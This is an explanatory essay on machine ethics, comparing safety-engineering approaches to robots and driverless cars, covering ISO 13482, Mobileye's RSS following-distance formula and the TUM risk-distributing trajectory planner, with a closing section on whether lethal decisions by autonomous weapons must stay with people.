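If this is right, "artificial moral agent" is a contradiction in terms, but the question of what the software should take into account is still open. The hospital's delivery robot can have a limit on jostling patients whether or not it acts voluntarily, and Fossa thinks that many machine ethicists want only this kind of "morally sensitive" tool. Winfield similarly holds that a robot's good intentions are those of its designers. Much of the dispute is therefore about the term "artificial moral agent", and the remaining question is whether people can do all the moral thinking before the robot starts work.

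### How often does a robot face a forced choice?

Formosa and Ryan's case depends heavily on driverless cars that must choose whom to hit. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue that such situations are too rare and too hard to detect to guide engineering or policy. In a real dilemma, every option leads to serious harm, yet the car has enough time and control to choose one. A car with that much control can usually brake or steer clear.

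True dilemmas are hard to detect reliably partly because they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one emergency in a million is a true dilemma, and that the software recognises every one but also mistakes one ordinary emergency in a thousand for a dilemma. In a million emergencies it would report about 1,001 dilemmas, only one of them real. In the other thousand, a car that responded by selecting a victim might hit someone it could have avoided. A rule to brake hard and stay in control would do better, even if it handled the one real dilemma badly.

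This is a good reason not to build a car around trolley problems, but it doesn't cover all three of Formosa and Ryan's cases. Patients refuse tablets every day, and a robot can easily detect a refusal. It also doesn't cover the small decisions about speed and distance that a car makes continuously, which affect how likely other people are to get hurt.

### How safe is safe enough?

Safety engineers need a way to decide when to stop reducing a risk. For robots that help people in daily life, the main international standard is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014. It covers mobile servant robots, devices that physically assist a person's movements and robots that carry people. It leaves out medical devices, military robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h.

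Under the standard, a manufacturer lists the hazards and estimates each risk from the probability and severity of the harm. It then applies remedies in a fixed order. It first tries to design the hazard out, for example by rounding an edge or limiting a motor's power. Next it adds protection, such as a sensor that stops the arm, and it relies on warnings to the user only after that. It repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

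ISO 13482 treats a wrong decision by the robot as a hazard like any other. The designer can make the decision more reliable or limit the damage when it goes wrong. For example, a robot that cannot reliably tell a glass of water from a glass of bleach could ask a person to confirm, or have no access to the cupboard where the bleach is kept. Like the guard on a lawnmower, these measures protect people without requiring a theory of ethics in the machine.

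ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writing safety standards, defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, given society's current values. Deciding what risk is acceptable is therefore a moral and political judgment that no calculation can supply. In practice the manufacturer usually makes this judgment first, and a certifier, regulator or court may review it. The draft revision of ISO 13482 extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, so the same judgment will cover many more machines and affect bystanders who never agreed to use one.

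A standard also requires evidence that the machine will perform as its designers claim. In Sifakis's *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), safety is a goal the system must maintain at every moment, unlike reaching a destination, which it achieves once. Critical systems may need failure rates of around one per hundred million hours, and Sifakis writes that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. Engineers cannot inspect a learned component the way they can inspect a guard or a hand-written rule. Anyone who thinks safety engineering is enough must therefore explain how to surround such components with parts engineers can verify.

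### A duty of care as a formula

The most exact attempt at this comes from the driving-technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, under which people owe reasonable care to anyone their acts could harm. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an interpretation of this duty that is precise enough for software to check. It gives a distance in metres, whereas the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to a careful and competent human driver.

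No car can always avoid a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop the others from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash and that compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They argue that there would be no accidents if every road user followed their model.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a proof of safety because road tests would take too long. It puts human driving at one death per million hours and sets a target a thousand times lower, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate. Those miles would have to be driven again after every change to the planning software. A clean record can also mislead, because a car that causes one death per million hours on average still has about a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one.

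Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page sums the model up in five rules, none of which specifies which of two people a car should hit. The car should keep a safe distance from the car in front, not cut in recklessly, and give up its right of way if another driver wrongly takes it. It should be cautious where it cannot see well, as at a crowded school drop-off. It must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, even if that means crossing a lane line.

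The safe following distance comes from a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The derivation has four steps:

1. Before it responds, the rear car may still be accelerating, at up to a. It covers v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v stops in v²/2b, so the rear car needs at most another (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b.
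3. The front car, which brakes at no more than B, travels at least v_f²/2B before it stops.
4. The gap must cover the difference between the two cars' distances.

The minimum distance is therefore

d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, works through the physics in more detail and corrects a small error in the original derivation.

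Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time. It will then brake at no less than 4 m/s², and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes and is then moving at 22 metres per second. It needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The two-second rule that many human drivers learn would give 40 metres.

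If the gap falls below the minimum, the car must brake until it is safe again or the car has stopped. Saving time is no excuse for driving closer, so the distance works as a moral constraint even though its designers call it safety. Its size depends heavily on the two braking values:

| Braking the rear car can count on (m/s²) | Hardest braking assumed for the front car (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
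|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 48.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 36.3 |
| 6 | 6 | 28.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 26.3 |

The formula for a safe following distance comes from physics, but people choose the values used in it, and those values determine how much risk others bear. Suppose a designer assumes that cars in front never brake harder than 6 m/s², and the car follows at 48.2 metres. If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s² and everything else goes as badly as the model allows, the rear car hits it at about 29 km/h. The people in the front car bear much of that risk without having been asked.

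Larger gaps between cars also reduce the number a road can carry. With cars five metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,170 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 metres and about 1,740 with gaps of 36.3 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid overly defensive driving that would confuse other drivers and block traffic. They also said that the values should come from discussion with regulators.

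Others have since checked parts of the model. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that cars following RSS do not collide along the direction of travel. The proof relies on the model's assumptions about braking and response, and it cannot show that a particular car on a wet road meets them. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* goes beyond what the proof establishes and predicts that such cars would be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth the rate of human-driven vehicles.

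RSS has also become a common reference for researchers. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test situations, describes it as widely adopted but too cautious for finding the limits of what a car can physically avoid. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) builds on RSS's safe distances. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers use RSS only as a secondary check, behind a model tied to a United Nations regulation, when deciding whether a simulated crash was the automated car's fault. They replay the crash with a reference model controlling the car's response, and if the car then avoids the collision, they attribute the original crash to the driving system.

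Fixed braking values remain a weakness because grip and braking power change with the road and the vehicle. *VLM-CASE* (2026) explains that values engineers set at the design stage therefore turn out either unsafe or too cautious. It proposes an AI model that interprets images and adapts the safety margins to the conditions. This could make the distances more accurate, but they would then depend on the kind of learned component that Sifakis says cannot yet guarantee safety on its own.

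Standards bodies have taken up the approach. According to Mobileye, an industry alliance in China approved a standard that uses RSS to define minimum safe distances, dangerous situations and proper responses. The engineering association IEEE published a related standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake, but leaves others to set the numbers.

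## The view that people should set the distribution of risk in advance

A third group of writers thinks the main moral decisions about driverless cars are choices like how to set the braking values that IEEE 2846 leaves open. They argue that a car can distribute risk well without reasoning about right and wrong, but that designers and the public have to decide openly what a good distribution is.

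### Ordinary driving moves risk between people

Suppose a driverless car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. A 2014 patent describes software that would move the car slightly to the right, away from the truck. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) accepts that this probably makes traffic safer overall, because a collision with a small car tends to be less severe than one with a truck. But over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, so the software would have moved risk from one group to another without anyone's consent.

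Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, finds the same kind of choice in the following distances and pedestrian clearances that Gerdes and Thornton also discuss. Human drivers make these choices by habit, and their habits differ. Software makes the same choice every time, so a tiny imbalance adds up. If a lane position raises the chance of hitting the small car by one in a hundred million, and a fleet takes that position a billion times a year, it will cause about ten extra crashes a year. (The figures are illustrative.)

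In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) imagines a bus veering into a driverless car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can swerve off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane, which is unlikely. Otherwise, it causes a worse crash than hitting the bus head-on. A programmer decides what the car will do months or years in advance, which Goodall calls a disadvantage, but this also gives people outside the company time to examine and dispute the logic.

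Goodall uses the work of Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, to judge whether a distribution of risk is fair. Hansson distinguishes those who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. A passenger in a driverless car is exposed to risk but also gets a ride. The driver of the small car next to it is only exposed, while the manufacturer decides and profits. Hansson's seven questions include whether the exposed people benefit, whether compensation could make the distribution fairer, whether the exposed people have a say and the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker gains from risks that others bear. The lane-position software does badly on nearly all of them. Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, also thinks that ethicists should study everyday driving instead of trolley cases, and that disputes about everyday driving call for political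 answers.

### Putting a price on each risk

Goodall recommends risk management, which multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and compares the totals. He illustrates it with a patent that Google received in 2015. A driverless car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give its sensors a better view, but the move has risks and costs of its own:

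| Possible event | Size | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its current camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
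| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The sizes are only examples, but the result depends heavily on them. The four possible collisions add up to 6.5, while the spoiled right turn counts for 50. By these figures, hitting a pedestrian is as bad as spoiling 2,000 turns. Official figures also imply an exchange rate between death and delay. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million and an hour of a person's travel time at $13.30, which makes one death equal to about 81 years of delay.

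Goodall favors writing such numbers down because people can check them. After a crash, investigators can trace the calculation and engineers can adjust it. The method also always produces a recommendation. He contrasts it with Gerdes and Thornton's ranked rules against collisions. A car following those rules might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle altogether, instead of braking and having a mild collision.

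But the lowest total is not always fair, as the truck and the small car show, and Goodall describes two further problems. The first is that the dollar value of a death applies to small risks spread over many people, and paying $9.4 million does not entitle anyone to kill someone. He therefore suggests that the value of a life in the calculation should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. The second is that the calculation could discriminate unintentionally. If cars keep a longer distance behind heavy vehicles, which do more damage in a crash, a larger share of their crashes will involve small, cheap cars, most of which may belong to poorer people.

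### A planner with several measures of fairness

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this approach into working software at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), drawing on German and EU ethics recommendations. Their planner repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, and calculates the risk that each trajectory would impose on every road user.
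2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for every trajectory in the best level that has any.
4. It carries out the cheapest one for a single time step, then starts again.

Risk here is the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the harm, H. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury or worse, which the researchers estimated from US crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

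Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The harm is then

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The constants come from the crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

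Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h hits the back of a bicycle travelling at 18 km/h, and the bicycle and its rider together weigh 90 kilograms. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by about 30 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The crash therefore counts as a large harm to the cyclist but a negligible harm to anyone in the car.

Some of the moral choices concern what to leave out of the formula. Geisslinger and colleagues excluded age, gender and damage to property, and declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also had to correct the data. Geisslinger (2024) explains in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that crash records make an impact on the driver's side of a car look worse than the same impact on the other side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Without a correction,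 the planner would have assigned a front-seat passenger a lower probability of the same injury than a driver.

People set a maximum acceptable risk in advance. If any trajectories stay within that limit, the planner must choose one of them, however much time it loses, so the limit is a moral constraint. If none do, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares the trajectories by risk alone.

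Among valid trajectories, the planner adds up the costs of risk, discomfort and delay. The risk cost is

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

where each w is a weight. With n road users, and R_i as the risk to person i, the terms are:

- **Total risk:** J_B = ΣR_i / n, the average risk per person. For a fixed number of people, it is lowest when the total is lowest.
- **Equality:** J_E = Σ|R_i − R_j| / (number of pairs), the average difference in risk between two people.
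- **The worst-off:** J_M = (largest H_i)^γ, the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however improbable. Because H is below 1, an exponent γ above 1 shrinks this term, which would otherwise dominate the much smaller risks.
- **Responsibility:** J_R = Σ r_i·R_i, where r_i runs from 0 to just under 1 and measures how far person i is responsible for the danger. The minus sign in the risk cost makes that person's risk count for less.

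The term for the worst-off goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the people who do worst under them.

### Overtaking a cyclist

A driverless car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The driverless car can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide by moving into the oncoming lane, or wait behind. The table gives made-up risks per 10,000 for each person. It leaves out the term for the worst-off because calculating it would require information about the harms themselves.

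| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 12 | 0 | 4.33 | 8.00 |
| Pass wide | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Wait behind | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Waiting is the safest option for everyone, including the cyclist, so the car overtakes only if delay has a downside. Let d be the size of that downside, in the same units as the risks. A planner that counts only its passenger compares d with the passenger's risk from overtaking, which is 1 if the car passes close to the cyclist and 2 if it moves into the oncoming lane. If d is greater than 1, the car overtakes and passes close.

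A planner that minimises average risk compares scores of 4.33 for passing close, 2.33 for passing wide and 0.33 + d for waiting. It waits until d exceeds 2 and then passes wide. Adding the equality term with the same weight changes the scores to 12.33, 3.00 and 1.00 + d. This raises the score for passing close far more than the other two, but the car still stops waiting at the same point, because passing wide spreads the risk as evenly as waiting does.

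Adding a ceiling of 2 in 10,000 on the risk to each person would make the car wait, however large d is, because passing close exposes the cyclist to a risk of 12 in 10,000 and passing wide exposes her to 3 in 10,000. The car recalculates constantly, so once the oncoming car has gone by, it may be able to give the cyclist enough room to keep her risk within the ceiling. With a ceiling of 3 in 10,000, it could pass wide immediately, so whoever sets the ceiling decides whether the car must wait.

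### Should a rule-breaker's safety count for less?

Geisslinger and colleagues include responsibility for two main reasons. They think it unfair to treat people who create a danger exactly like those who do not. They also worry that pedestrians will step in front of driverless cars on purpose, knowing that the cars will stop. The planner calculates the area that each person can reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner can treat the person as responsible for it. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because of the mass they bring into traffic.

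The formula divides the term for total risk by the number of road users, n, but in the 2022 preprint it does not divide the responsibility term. Person i's risk is then multiplied by w_B·(1/n − r_i) in the combined cost. This factor is negative whenever r_i is larger than 1/n, so raising that person's risk lowers the cost.

Suppose the cyclist has just ridden through a red light and the planner sets her responsibility at 0.5. Without the division, the total risk and responsibility terms together give −1.67 for passing close, 0.83 for passing wide and −0.17 for waiting. The planner would pass close even if waiting carried no penalty. The equality term would prevent this if it had the same weight as the other two, but if a designer gave equality a small weight, the car would get a better score by endangering her.

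Geisslinger and colleagues wrote that sharing the weight w_B would stop the planner from ever trying to raise such a person's risk without any benefit. That holds only if the responsibility term is also divided by n. Geisslinger makes this correction in his dissertation, where he warns that the car might otherwise deliberately increase the danger to a rule-breaker. With the division, the three options cost 2.33, 1.83 and 0.17, so the planner again ranks passing close last. (Readers who look up the preprint may also find J_B printed in place of J_R at the end of the risk formula, which would cancel the term for total risk. An earlier version by Geisslinger and colleagues has the correct term.)

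Even the corrected term discounts the risk to people whom few would blame. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing from an attacker, and that the software cannot tell which. A small child who runs after a ball is also outside the area the rules allow. Setting r to zero for every pedestrian would avoid this, but it would no longer deter people from stepping out on purpose.

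### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and highways. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were dangerous situations created by hand. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

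Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one, but exposed other people, especially vulnerable road users, to much less. Vulnerable road users still bore more risk than anyone else, because a collision hurts them more.

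The simulated accidents gave weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the accident figures are a more demanding test than estimated risk. The planner works by minimising estimated risk, so a fall in that estimate shows mainly that the software works as intended.

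The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. On a real road, the driver behind might brake when the car waits for a cyclist, or might lose patience and overtake them both. The researchers left the responsibility term out of the test because road users on fixed paths could not learn to behave better. TUM (2023) announced that it would test the software on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR.

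### Risk from the other driver's seat

An automated car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may see the other vehicle clearly and calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver cannot see it coming. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that a planner should also estimate the risk as other road users see it, including how uncertain they are about what the car will do.

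Researchers built a driving planner with three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic setting minimises it from the perspective of everyone else, and the collective setting minimises the average of the two. They ran the planner in 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 were at lane merges and 65 came from recordings of a US highway.

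The collective setting lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent compared with the egoistic setting, and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk. It put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let that vehicle pass. Across the T-junction scenarios, the collective car covered only about 1 percent less distance than the egoistic car. When others could easily predict its movements, the collective car sometimes drove more assertively, for example by merging into a narrow gap.

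The percentages describe estimated risk, not injuries, and the other vehicles again did not react. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate how others see a driverless car are still at an early stage. The passengers, who pay for the ride, would bear the increase in the car's own risk.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for treating a collision as equally risky for both sides. Their criticism is valid for uncertainty but not for harm, since the Munich formula gives a cyclist a much larger change of speed than the car that hits her. A more serious problem emerged when they used WaleNet, the Munich group's prediction network. It often predicted physically impossible movements, and it understated the uncertainty in the first moments of a prediction. They replaced such predictions with a simpler calculation. A planner that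 weighs everyone's risk fairly can still endanger a cyclist if it wrongly predicts where she is going.

### Learning to distribute risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving program using the same terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off, but left out responsibility. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The program gained 25 points for reaching its destination. It lost 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. It also had to keep the expected level of the risks it created below a limit.

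Li and Okhrin trained the program on 1,300 scenarios from traffic that the driverless-car company Waymo had recorded, and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

| What the program counted in training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Only the car's risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Counting everyone's risk seems to have protected the car as well. Li and Okhrin take this as a sign that cooperative driving benefits everyone. But the risk to others varied so much between scenarios that the gap between 0.099 and 0.071 is weak evidence. With the loosest limit, the car was safer under the program that counted only the car's risk. With a simpler training method and the strictest limit, the program designed to count everyone's risk put others at more risk (0.213) than the one that counted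 only the car's (0.158). A program can therefore drive unfairly despite having a fair cost function if it fails to learn from that function.

In one test scenario, much like the example of the cyclist on a narrow road, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with congestion in the oncoming lane. The full program stayed behind the cyclist, while versions with a part removed, and the one without a risk term, tried to squeeze past. But the program limited only the total risk it expected to accumulate over time, not the risk to each person, so an uneventful drive afterwards could offset a high risk to one cyclist.

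Training also removes the traceable calculations that attracted Goodall to risk management. People still choose the penalties and the limit in advance, but after a crash an investigator cannot simply look up which number made the car pull out.

### Conflicting principles and who should weigh them

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, a published comment criticises the Munich planner for taking some ethical principles out of context and for using principles that can directly oppose each other. Both objections have some merit. Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society, under which people live their whole lives, and his reasoning does not obviously carry over to a manoeuvre lasting three seconds.

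A question from a survey by Geisslinger shows how the principles can conflict. Under option A, one person has an 80% chance of suffering a harm of 0.6 and another is safe. Under option B, the first has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4, and the second has a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both. Equality favors B, where the two people's risks are 0.28 and 0.20 instead of 0.48 and 0. The principle of protecting the worst-off favors A, because nobody can suffer a harm greater than 0.6 under it.

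Geisslinger's case for combining the principles anyway is that each one fails when it works alone:

- Minimising total risk would give one person a 50% chance of the greatest harm, when the alternative was to give two people a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 each.
- Equality would choose certain and maximal harm for two people over a 10% chance of slight harm for one of them, because the two would then be equally badly off.
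- Protecting the worst-off would inflict certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to spare two people a 50% chance of the greatest harm, although the total risk would be slightly higher.

The example about equality is decisive. The one about the worst-off is less so, since many people would accept a certain injury to avoid an even chance of dying. Still, the examples show why a designmight want several principles. These can conflict without any error in the software, and somebody then has to set their weights, because the principles don't determine the weights.

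Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights and the ceiling open, and said that a consensus among all road users should settle them. The survey was a first attempt to find the weights. Participants answered nine questions of this kind as outside observers who were not at risk themselves. Geisslinger borrowed this idea from Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who picks option B in the example gives equality more weight than protection of the worst-off. A program searches for the weights that best fit a participant's nine answers. If no weights match all nine, it reports how large the mismatch is.

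The method turns moral opinions into numbers that a planner can use, and it identifies people whose views do not match any mixture of the three principles. But anyone could take part online, so the participants may not resemble road users. Hansson's questions also cover people exposed to risk whom nobody can inform or include in the decision, such as a seven-year-old on a bicycle. The survey did not set the responsibility values or the ceiling, although the ceiling overrode every weight in the cyclist example.

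*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision Making* (2023) seeks a limit on acceptable risk for driverless cars by comparing them with other means of transport and allowing for the ethical and psychological factors that affect whether people accept a risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, lower limits could reduce the risk on the road. Such comparisons suit passengers better than people outside the car, because a train passenger accepts a small risk in return for the journey, while a cyclist gets no benefit from the car that overtakes her.

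## The view that some decisions must stay with people: autonomous weapons

The planners in driverless cars are meant to keep the risk to every road user low. That rule cannot work for an autonomous weapon, because its user intends to harm some of the people near it. Someone or something has to decide whom the weapon may attack and how much harm to others is acceptable. Many lawyers, campaigners and philosophers hold that a person must make these decisions, however well the machine performs.

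### Two legal tests

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, places its duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. The main rules are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts its two central tests, distinction and proportionality, as customary law, which binds every state.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. A civilian loses this protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains it by surrendering or when too badly wounded to fight. The test therefore depends on what people are doing as well as who they are. A man with a rifle, for example, may be a fighter, a policeman or a shepherd guarding his flock.

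Suppose an autonomous weapon that can attack repeatedly circles above a road searching for military trucks, and that it recognises 95% of them and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for them. If 1,000 vehicles pass and five are military, the weapon attacks about five military trucks and ten civilian vehicles. If 500 of the 1,000 are military, it attacks about 475 military trucks and five civilian vehicles. The software is identical in both cases, so whether using the weapon on a particular road respects distinction depends largely on who picks the road and how carefully, which a laboratory accuracy score cannot show.

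Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so lawyers judge an attacker by what a reasonable commander would have expected at the time.

No unit measures both civilian deaths and military advantage. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, illustrates this kind of problem with two cases. A formula gives the volumes of two cylinders in the same unit, but nobody can score two immigration policies for justice, because justice has no unit. People can still compare some options without one. Rejecting applicants because of their names, for example, is plainly less just than setting fair quotas. Proportionality also has clear cases at the extremes. Flattening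 a full apartment block to kill one sniper is excessive, but blowing up an ammunition depot at the risk of breaking a farmer's windows is not.

The hard cases lie between the extremes. Suppose a planner assigns 10 points to destroying a truck full of rockets and predicts that the attack will kill two civilians. It will attack if it assigns less than five points to each civilian death. The law doesn't specify either value. Goodall could use official figures to weigh deaths against delay, but no government publishes figures for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. That advantage also depends on the wider plan. Destroying a bridge may be vital before an enemy column crosses it and nearly worthless afterward.

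Kozlovski describes choices in which neither option is better and yet the two are not equally good, such as whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Two careful commanders could disagree about an attack in this way without either making a mistake. One response is to pick a more precise standard arbitrarily, as a programmer does by fixing the value of a civilian's life at five points for every attack. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks instead that a person can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it. If she is right, it matters that a person makes the choice. But her theory suits a choice of career better than an attack, because the commander, unlike the musician, mostly does not bear the consequences of the commitment.

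### The case for a human decision

One argument for keeping people in charge is about dignity. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Asaro argued that the rights to life and due process create a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has determined, in that individual case, that the force is legitimate. A court likewise owes a defendant a person's judgment, even if software could predict the verdict. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch added in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means.

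In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) call this an objection of principle because it would apply however advanced the machine became. They attribute it to the Holy See, among others, and cite Wallach for the view that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves.

Critics can answer that people already kill without much regard for dignity. An artillery crew shelling a position 20 kilometres away never sees its victims, and a soldier who kills out of hatred shows no respect for the person he kills. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the gunners know they are killing people and could refuse.

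The objection that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians is harder to answer. If an autonomous weapon killed five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, the argument from dignity would require accepting five more deaths so that a person made each decision. People who accept side constraints like Nozick's may be willing to do that. But they have to hold that a machine's choice to kill someone is a wrong in addition to the death itself, and many people don't share that intuition. The argument also applies only to weapons that attack people, and not, for example, to a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

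A second argument is that the legal tests depend on context. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote in 2018 that a robot able to tell civilians from fighters would also have to recognise, in changing surroundings, civilians who only appear to be taking part in armed resistance. Better software weakens this objection, and image recognition has improved a lot since then. But a program can score well while relying on the wrong features. They cite one that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, though the researchers who built it had chosen the training pictures to produce this mistake. In war, the enemy has good reason to look for such mistakes and exploit them.

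Proportionality depends less on recognition. A weapon that identified every object and person correctly would still need information about the military value of destroying the target that day. A commander could supply this information, but would then be making much of the judgment.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, relies heavily on the third argument, which is that a person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, so its user has to judge proportionality before knowing the circumstances of the attack. For example, a school bus may pull up next to the target after the weapon is activated.

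In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed to target people. It recommended limiting the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. According to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the United Nations talks, one delegation in early 2026 also wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that do not allow meaningful human control.

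Engineers and commanders get clearer instructions from the argument about prediction than from the other two. That argument allows a weapon to choose the moment of attack as long as a person has limited the area, time and targets tightly enough to foresee the results.

### Arkin's case for machines that obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from how soldiers behave, drawing on a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a civilian or damaged Iraqi property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to report mistreating civilians.

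Arkin thinks a robot could do better than this for several reasons:

- It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target, even at the cost of its own destruction.
- It feels no fear or panic, and no wish to avenge a dead friend.
- People under stress tend to fit new information into a pattern they already expect, and software need not do so.
- It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.
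- A robot working alongside soldiers could record and report abuses, and its presence might discourage them.

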